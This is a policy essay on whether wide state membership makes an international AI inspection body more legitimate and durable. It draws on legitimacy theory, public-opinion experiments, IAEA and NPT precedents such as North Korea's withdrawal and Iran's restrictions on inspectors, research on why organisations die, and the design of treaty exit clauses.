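A treaty can enter into force and still struggle if governments and voters don't accept its authority. Suppose an AI body ordered a company to stop a training run. The company's government would have to enforce the order even if it disagreed, and this would be easier if its citizens believed the body had the right to issue it. Wide membership probably helps to persuade them, but people also care whether the body works, and a state can be a member without having much say in its decisions.

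### The right to rule and the belief in it

Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two senses of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning to make rules and penalize those who break them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has this right. A body could be legitimate in either sense without being legitimate in the other.

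People who accept an institution's authority have a reason to follow even the rules they see no merit in. An AI body would rely on this a good deal because any limit on training is partly arbitrary. A government told to enforce a limit of 10^25 operations may sincerely think that 10^26 would be safe.

Fair procedure and good results can both contribute to legitimacy, but legitimacy is distinct from both. If an assembly of 193 states voted fairly for AI limits that did nothing, the fairness of the vote would give people little reason to obey them. Two powerful governments that stopped a dangerous project without consulting anyone would not gain a general right to command everyone else by doing so.

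Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of the right to rule. They reject the consent of all states because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no authority to pass on, and because requiring unanimity would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states is a better test, but democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. Global democracy would need a worldwide public and a worldwide system of elections, neither of which exists.

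Their own standard presumes that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, though a few may stay out. It then adds three criteria:

1. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights.
2. It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
3. Its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and goals.

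Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also want it to publish the information critics need and let them challenge whom it is accountable to. They treat the criteria as matters of degree, so an institution may fall short on one and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

None of this sets a minimum number of members. A body of forty states that caught dangerous training runs and published its methods could have a better claim to rule than a body of 190 that did neither. American refusal to join would count against the body's legitimacy, since the United States is a democracy and would have most of the inspected sites. But Buchanan and Keohane allow an exception, because a body set up to restrain unjust wars would hardly lose legitimacy if a democracy fighting such a war objected. Supporters of an AI body might make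 the same argument about a country racing towards dangerous AI, though that country's government would deny that the cases were alike.

Their argument also implies that wide membership is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it seems. A weak state that would be seriously harmed by staying out of the World Trade Organization has not joined voluntarily in any strong sense. If suppliers sold advanced chips only to states that accepted inspection, as Belfield proposes, many states would join an AI body for the same reason. The body would gain members and coverage, but the members' consent would add little to its right to rule.

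### What survey experiments have found

Researchers can more easily study whether people *believe* that a body has the right to rule. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a late-2016 survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Respondents rated their confidence in the UN and the International Monetary Fund from 0 to 10. A control group answered straight away, while the others first read a short statement crediting the organisation with one good quality.

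| What respondents read about the organisation | Rise in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| It is good for democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| It makes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| It gives an equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

An equal say had the smallest effect, and it was not statistically significant in security, climate or economic policy when Dellmuth and colleagues looked at each separately. In security, the field closest to arms inspection, only openness and the effect on democracy clearly raised confidence. However, participants were responding to a single sentence, and none of them read anything about the number of members.

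Research on climate agreements tests the effect of membership size more directly. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013) describes experiments by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve with 8,500 people in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 80 increased support for an agreement by about 15 percentage points. Doubling its cost to households, from 0.5% to 1% of GDP, reduced support by 10 points. People also preferred agreements with penalties and independent monitoring, which is encouraging for an inspectorate.

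A later experiment suggests why participation matters. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax in their own country. Support was 53% if the country acted alone and 59% if other major economies did the same. Among people told that the tax would prevent most of the damage from climate change, support rose from 57% to 62% when the other countries took part. Among those told that it would prevent only a little, the other countries' participation made almost no difference to support.

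The question mentioned *major* economies, so it doesn't show that voters care whether one more small state joins. In AI, the obvious equivalents are the United States and China. A body with 191 members but neither of those two might get little of this extra support, because voters could see that it would not restrain the leading developers.

The closest test of enlargement itself comes from the European Union. *Making the Club Stronger* (Ferry, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,104 Italians, some of whom were told that Croatia had just adopted the euro or joined the Schengen area, where most border checks have ended. This news raised the EU's perceived legitimacy by 16 to 18% of a standard deviation, a small effect. In a second survey of 1,374 Italians, news of Croatia or Bulgaria joining Schengen had no statistically significant effect on perceived legitimacy. Both countries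 were already in the EU and had met demanding conditions, so even the first result is weak evidence about an AI body that admitted any country.

The best evidence on AI covers international regulation in general. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed pairs of hypothetical proposals for AI rules to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.

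Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, though it was stronger for military AI. It was absent in the two countries where an inspectorate would need it most, as Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Well-educated, well-paid professionals did not differ significantly from other people on this question.

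Public opinion would therefore not force either government to join, but it would not stop an American president who wanted to join. Political leaders could also change public opinion. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups affected participants' views of five organisations more than the organisations' own messages did. If a president attacked an AI body, its own publicity would probably not undo the effect on public opinion.

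### Members without much say

Membership gives a state duties but may give it very little influence over them. A small country's influence would be quite different under the nuclear agency's Board of Governors, under an assembly with equal votes, and under the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Who decides | How they get their seats | What a member without an AI industry can do |
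|---|---|---|
| A board like the IAEA's, with 35 seats for about 180 members | The most advanced states hold some; all members elect the other 22 | Vote in elections and sometimes hold a seat |
| An assembly of all members | Every state has one vote | Outvote the United States with others' help |
| An Executive Council of the United States and China | The agreement names them | Accept the decisions, leave, or hope the council expands |

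The IAEA's Board lets a small group of members settle serious questions. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, so about a tenth of the agency's members made the decision. The other members had at least helped elect most of the voting governments to the Board.

Giving each state one vote gives people in small states more voting power than people in large ones. In an assembly of all 193 UN members, the 97 smallest could form a majority with less than 5% of the world's population. Lefkowitz (2016) points out in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that, on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, law made by equal votes would be illegitimate if the voters' stakes were unequal. Stakes in AI do differ, but it is hard to say whose are greater. The United States and China have invested far more money in AI than other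 countries, but a person in Kenya has as much to lose from a catastrophe as a person in California.

Scher and colleagues defend their two-power council on the grounds that it reflects who controls AI. They would allow it to expand to other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. Taiwan or the Netherlands would probably be admitted before Nigeria because of their chip industries, even though Nigeria has 200 million people. Dellmuth and colleagues cite Tana Johnson's finding that organisations are seen as less legitimate when they give states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

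National interest also affects how ordinary citizens judge voting rules. According to Democracy Without Borders, researchers asked people in six countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, to choose between designs for the UN. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022) reports wide support for organs that represent citizens more directly, but preferences also depended on whether the respondent's country would gain or lose influence.

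An AI body could split decisions between a small council, which could respond to an undeclared training run within days, and a board with seats for every region, which would set the limits and review the council's actions. The United States and China would probably still demand a veto over new limits on themselves, but they would have a weaker case for vetoing findings that they had broken existing ones.

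### Haves and have-nots

The longest-running complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it divides its parties into two classes. The five that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, and the rest may not have any. Indian officials have called this "nuclear apartheid".

The treaty's defenders reply that the division was meant to be temporary, since the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But more than half a century after the treaty took effect, all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons. States without them also gain from the treaty if it keeps their neighbours from getting the bomb, so many can resent the division and still prefer the treaty to having none.

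An AI treaty could use a cutoff date in almost the same way as the nuclear treaty. Suppose it allowed only companies that had frontier models before 2027 to go on developing them, under inspection. Nearly all of those companies would be American or Chinese, so a government that wanted its own developer would be asking for something that other countries already had.

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids part of the problem because its ban on large training runs would apply to the United States and China too. But it would still let people use current AI applications, and some existing models exceed the new training limit. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit. An Indian company that started after the treaty could not train a model on that scale, though better algorithms might eventually let it match the older model with less computation. Scher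 and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but other countries might object that the plan preserves that lead.

Drafters could reduce the inequality by guaranteeing every member access to the permitted models on the same terms and by having inspections start in the United States and China. They could also set a date to review the limits. The nuclear powers promised disarmament without a timetable, so other states would have good reason to ask for one this time.

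### Who has been left out so far

The first argument for including everyone is that if a company lost control of a dangerous model, the harm would spread beyond the states that had supervised it. People elsewhere can't vote in American elections or influence the Chinese government, so an international body may be the only place where anyone has to answer to them. Buchanan and Keohane's worry that democracies neglect foreigners supports this argument. They also think weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states when those states act outside institutions than when they dominate them.

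AI diplomacy has mostly excluded governments in the global South. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 states, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of them. Only seven had taken part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States.

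The number of states outside all such initiatives is lower now, mainly because of China. Of the twenty countries that signed the September Call, only Bahrain and Kazakhstan were among the 118. The Shanghai agreement has brought in at least 16 of the 118, including Pakistan, Cuba, Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam. If the advisory body added both initiatives to its seven, roughly 90 to 100 states would still belong to none of the nine. Counting the UN's Global Dialogue, which invites every state, would bring the number to zero, but the original count left out UN initiatives.

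Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that many groups with restricted origins had opened up to other states.

| Initiative | Participation that Natorski reports |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28, including the EU |
| Global Partnership on AI | 14 states and the EU at the start, later 29 members |
| OECD recommendation on AI | 47, including the EU |
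| Friends of the G7's Hiroshima process | 54 states and the EU |
| American-led declaration on military AI | 47 states, later 58 |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | More than 60 countries, without the United States and Britain |
| Summits on responsible military AI | About 80 delegations |
| Chinese-led group on building AI capacity | 80 to 100 states |

The Chinese-led group, the largest, aims to help countries acquire AI skills. None of these initiatives inspects anyone. For most of them, a few governments wrote the text and then invited others to support it, so a country could be listed as a supporter without having influenced the wording.

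Universal membership doesn't produce equal participation. Every state belongs to the UN, but Natorski found that involvement in its AI work varied with governments' interest and diplomatic capacity, and that many governments were indifferent. At first, developed countries were prominent among the sponsors of the American resolution on AI, and developing countries among the sponsors of the Chinese one. A small foreign ministry may have one official to follow AI, trade and climate. An inspectorate that wanted such members to take part would have to pay for travel and advice as well as give them a vote.

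### What a universal forum can get wrong

A body open to every state also admits governments that break its rules. Buchanan and Keohane cite Libya, which chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights in 2003, as an example of how members with notorious records discredited that body. An AI inspectorate could be discredited in a similar way if a government hiding a data centre won a seat on the board that judged violations.

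Voting rules can limit the danger that a member and its allies will block action against it. The chemical weapons treaty gives every party one vote, and in April 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The suspension came about four years after some of the attacks that prompted it, but Syria and its allies could not block it. Under a consensus rule, a single ally could have done so.

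Universal forums also include governments that do not represent their people. Natorski names Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus as consistent opponents of AI resolutions in the General Assembly, and it would be odd to treat these governments' consent as their people's consent. Yet an inspectorate that admitted only democracies would exclude China, and inspectors need access to a country's data centres whether or not its government legitimately represents its citizens. It would make more sense to admit such governments and bar any that broke the rules from the board.

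The UN's first Global Dialogue shows both the appeal and the difficulty of including everyone. Its chairs wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) accepts that the Dialogue's openness makes it legitimate but says it also makes agreement on substance harder.

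Government involvement can weaken expertise too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues that scientific panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments disregard scientists who ignore their concerns, but they damage the science if they interfere with its conclusions.

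In the UN's climate panel, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary, while scientists assess the evidence and write the report. A full cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate politics has become more divided. The UN's AI panel has to report every year, which leaves less time for review.

Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have on the AI panel. Developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and some role in guiding the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left the panel's working methods undecided. Both wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, but four of its forty experts have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Excluding everyone with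 such a job would protect the panel's independence but would also remove some of the people who know the newest systems best.

An AI inspectorate would need the same expertise and have even less time. If 190 governments had to approve each inspection report line by line, the developer might replace the model before they finished, and the accused state could bargain over the wording. The IAEA's practice is a better guide, because its members cannot edit the inspectors' findings.

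## Does wide membership make the body last longer?

An inspectorate that governments accept as legitimate can still fail. Its members may dissolve it, some may leave, or all may stay while the important ones stop cooperating. A membership list shows dissolutions and departures, but not members who have stopped cooperating. In 2023, for example, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, without withdrawing from it. The treaty remained in force, mostly on paper, until it expired in February 2026.

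### How organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Half of those 218 ended within twenty years of being founded. Governments dissolved 58 organisations and replaced 61 with successors, while 48 stopped meeting. Organisations ended more often during upheaval among the great powers. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations ended, as did 18% in the 1990s, compared with 5% in the 1980s.

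Organisations with more members were less likely to die. In the main estimate, each additional member is associated with a 3% lower risk of death, which compounds to a 96% lower risk for a hundred additional members. An effect that large is hard to believe, and the way the study counts members probably explains much of it. The study uses the number of members an organisation had when it died, or in 2015 if it survived. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 58 members of the League of Nations at its peak but only 23 when it dissolved in 1946. Using the later figure makes the League look like a small organisation, although it lost more than half its members before it died. Surviving organisations, meanwhile, could keep recruiting until 2015 as the number of states grew. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also warns that success may attract members.

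Comparing organisations by their membership in 1914 avoids part of this problem. Of the 47 organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War, 31 survived the war and the following decade. These had an average of 14 members in 1914, while the 16 that did not survive had an average of seven. However, 17 of the 19 technical organisations survived, and neither of the two security organisations did. The difference may therefore be due more to the organisations' work than to their size, since countries still needed to exchange mail regardless of who won the war.

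An AI inspectorate would be partly a technical body and partly a security one. Over the full two centuries, security organisations ended without a successor at about 1.8 times the rate of economic ones, and technical organisations did so at about half the economic rate.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, recorded the yearly membership of a sample of 150 organisations. The number of members had no detectable effect on whether an organisation died, but the size of its staff did. Organisations with more than 50 permanent employees had a 77 to 90% lower risk of dying, depending on the version of the model. Only 36 organisations died outright, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of membership.

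The staffing result has weaknesses too. Debre and Dijkstra lacked exact numbers for a third of the organisations, mostly ones that had failed, and classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a large staff. Governments also give more staff to organisations they value.

Only four organisations with large staffs ceased to exist. Three of them, including the League, ended after a major upheaval in world politics. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, promoted computing in developing countries. It ended after computing changed rapidly and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, began to compete with it. An AI inspectorate would need far more than 50 people, so it would probably survive as an organisation, but AI is changing even faster than computing did then.

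### Why states leave

States rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. By some calculations, about 90% of threats to leave do not lead to withdrawal. About half of the states that leave later rejoin.

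States mostly leave international bodies as a bargaining tactic. They are most likely to leave when their policies have drifted away from other members' or when their power is declining. A declining state expects to have less influence later, so it has reason to press its demands now. A country leading in AI might threaten to leave when its lead began to shrink, while its departure would still alarm everyone else.

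Organisations with strong enforcement powers did not lose members more often than others, which is encouraging for an inspectorate. But states that could not tolerate enforcement may never have joined those organisations.

An organisation's survival seems to depend more on which members leave than on how many. One or several departures do not usually end an organisation, but it is more likely to end if founding members leave. When an economically powerful state leaves, the organisation tends to last longer, possibly because the state returns or the remaining members carry out reforms. Other states may also follow a powerful state out. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries, including France, left over the next five years.

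### What happens when the largest contributor leaves

On 7 January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Only six of these are formal intergovernmental organisations with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Most of the rest are forums, funds, programmes and UN offices, and a few, such as the UN University, have no member states. Leaving six in one year would still be a record, because the United States had previously left only 18 such organisations in its history, and never more than two in a year. The list did not include the UN, NATO, the World Bank or the IAEA.

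The World Health Organization is an example of how losing the United States can affect an international body. The United States gave a year's notice of its withdrawal in January 2025. That May, the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than planned, and agreed to raise their own dues by 20%. The organisation later planned to cut more than a fifth of its posts. Also in May 2025, its members adopted an agreement on pandemics, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think might have been impossible if the United States had taken part in the negotiations. They also expect the loss of American money to shrink the organisation's programmes.

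The United States is due to leave UNESCO for the third time at the end of December 2026. It provided more than a fifth of UNESCO's regular budget until it stopped paying in 2011, but only about 8% of the agency's total budget when it announced this latest withdrawal. The UN Industrial Development Organization lost about a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and reorganised, and it still exists.

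Other governments could replace American funding for an AI inspection body, but not the right to inspect American data centres. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget. If it paid the same share of a $500 million annual inspection budget, other governments would need to cover $110 million a year to replace it.

### North Korea leaves the nuclear treaty

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

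North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its declaration of plutonium did not match their samples, and they asked to see two undeclared waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. The threat to leave helped North Korea win a deal, signed in 1994, under which it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

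The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

Many governments rejected this argument because they thought North Korea had to give a new three months' notice or could not escape responsibility for a breach by leaving. According to Finke, the UN does not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States treats North Korea as violating the treaty. The chairs of the parties' meetings have avoided a ruling by holding North Korea's nameplate themselves.

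The legal dispute made little practical difference. The Security Council took no action against North Korea when it left, and imposed its first broad sanctions only after the country tested a nuclear device in October 2006, 45 months after the announcement.

### Iran stays but restricts inspectors

Iran has remained a party to the treaty while keeping inspectors away from its most sensitive sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex near Isfahan. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

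A law suspending Iran's cooperation with the agency took effect on 2 July, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors two days later. Some returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor. On 9 September, Iran's foreign minister and the agency's director general agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections.

The Cairo agreement did not last long. Britain, France and Germany had already begun restoring earlier UN sanctions, which took effect again at the end of September. By November, inspectors had visited several undamaged sites but none of the three that the United States had bombed, and they had been unable to check the enriched uranium since June. When the Board demanded information and access on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. Iranian legislators have since drafted bills to leave the treaty.

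Iranians who favour withdrawal can point out that North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and two nuclear-armed states bombed it. Other governments may draw the same lesson, although North Korea could already shell Seoul before it had a bomb.

### Did wide membership raise the price of leaving?

Only one state has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 56 years, and wide membership may be part of the reason. When nearly every state belongs, announcing a withdrawal suggests that a government wants nuclear weapons. If the treaty had only sixty members, a state that left would join more than a hundred others outside it, so its departure would stand out less.

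The low number has other explanations. India, Israel and Pakistan might have been the most likely to leave, but they never joined. Members have also found that they can break the rules without leaving. The IAEA's Board has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Five of the six stayed in the treaty, so their breaches don't show up in the list of members.

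Keeping these states in was still useful. Libya gave up its weapons programme under inspection, and Romania's new government reported its predecessor's violations. The agency could estimate Iran's stock of enriched uranium in June 2025 only because its inspectors had been measuring it for years.

Wide membership probably makes formally leaving more damaging for a government. It also gives a dissatisfied government a reason to stay and obstruct inspectors, because obstruction attracts less attention than leaving. An AI body should therefore publish which inspections each member has allowed and refused. It should also say plainly when it can no longer verify a country's declaration, even if the country is still paying its dues.

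### How easy should it be to leave?

Governments are more willing to join a treaty if they can leave it. This would matter a lot for AI, because a government that lost a vote on new technical limits might be bound by limits it had never accepted. But an exit clause that reassures a hesitant government also lets it leave when the treaty starts to restrain it.

Omitting an exit clause does not stop governments from leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without such a clause can generally leave only if the other parties agree, or if the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty imply a right to leave. But when the World Health Organization refused to recognise the departure of several communist states around 1950 and called them inactive members, they stopped taking part anyway. Debre and Dijkstra found that withdrawal clauses had no detectable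 effect on whether organisations survived.

The table compares exit rules from treaties that Finke surveyed. It corrects the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Finke gives as six months.

| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | No exit before the end of 1936; one party's notice ends the treaty for all | Japan |
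| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | 1 year | No notice in the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody |

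Finke recommends that members of an agreement limiting the compute used in AI training be able to withdraw on four months' notice. Finke's aim is to give members time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. A frontier data centre can be built in about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound by the limit after the outsider's site was ready.

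Four months' notice is fairly short by past standards. It falls at the 28th percentile among the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in *Exit, No Exit* (2010).

The notice period seems to offer less protection if the departing state is a leading AI power. That state would already have its data centres and could complete a frontier training run in about 90 days. The other members would have about seven months between the notice and the new model, which is roughly the current American lead over China. They could use that time to respond, but only if inspectors stayed until the notice expired and the departing state had not started training early. The treaty should also say that a suspended notice restarts from the beginning, so that a government cannot copy North Korea and leave in a day.

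Finke's agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A fixed term may reassure governments that fear a permanent ban. But Finke notes that AI developers who were confident a fixed-term agreement would lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand.

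If every state capable of building frontier AI belonged, members would have less need for a quick way out. The studies of organisational survival don't measure this benefit of wide membership. Finke includes the exit clause largely because a non-member might have a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and would not recommend one if no non-member had that chance.

### What a single defection could do

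The nuclear treaty survived North Korea's departure partly because North Korea was a small country that needed 45 months to test a weapon. A leading AI power could train a new frontier model in about three months. If the United States left an AI body that every UN member had joined, the body would lose most of its coverage even though only one member had left. China would probably then stop limiting its own training, and the limits might collapse without any other state formally leaving.

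The naval treaty provided explicitly for a party leaving. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty's limits ended for every party two years later, so no other party had to restrain itself while Japan built freely. An AI agreement could release the remaining members from its training limits if either leading power left, but keep their declarations and inspections in force. The body would still know where the remaining members' chips were, which would make it easier to restore the limits if the departing state returned.

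New technology could also make inspections ineffective even if every state remained a member. Scher and colleagues warn that some developments would make reliable monitoring impossible, and that these become more likely the longer governments wait. Chips could spread more widely, more companies could learn to make them, or AI could speed up its own development. Their proposed research controls would therefore also cover work that endangers verification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no equivalent rule. Without such controls, or if they failed, inspectors might keep visiting registered data centres and finding nothing wrong while developers did the important work elsewhere.

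Finke describes a scheme that would make leaving physically difficult. Members would hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop AI development in another country by withholding its key. A state that left the agreement would be unable to use its locked chips until it removed the locks or replaced the hardware. Great powers may well refuse to give a rival that much control over their data centres, and the scheme would not restrict chips made without locks.

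Finke's own proposal assumes that no such system exists. A great power's main reason to keep the agreement would then be the damage to its reputation from breaking it. Reputation would matter less to a government that expected advanced AI to end its dependence on foreign trade.
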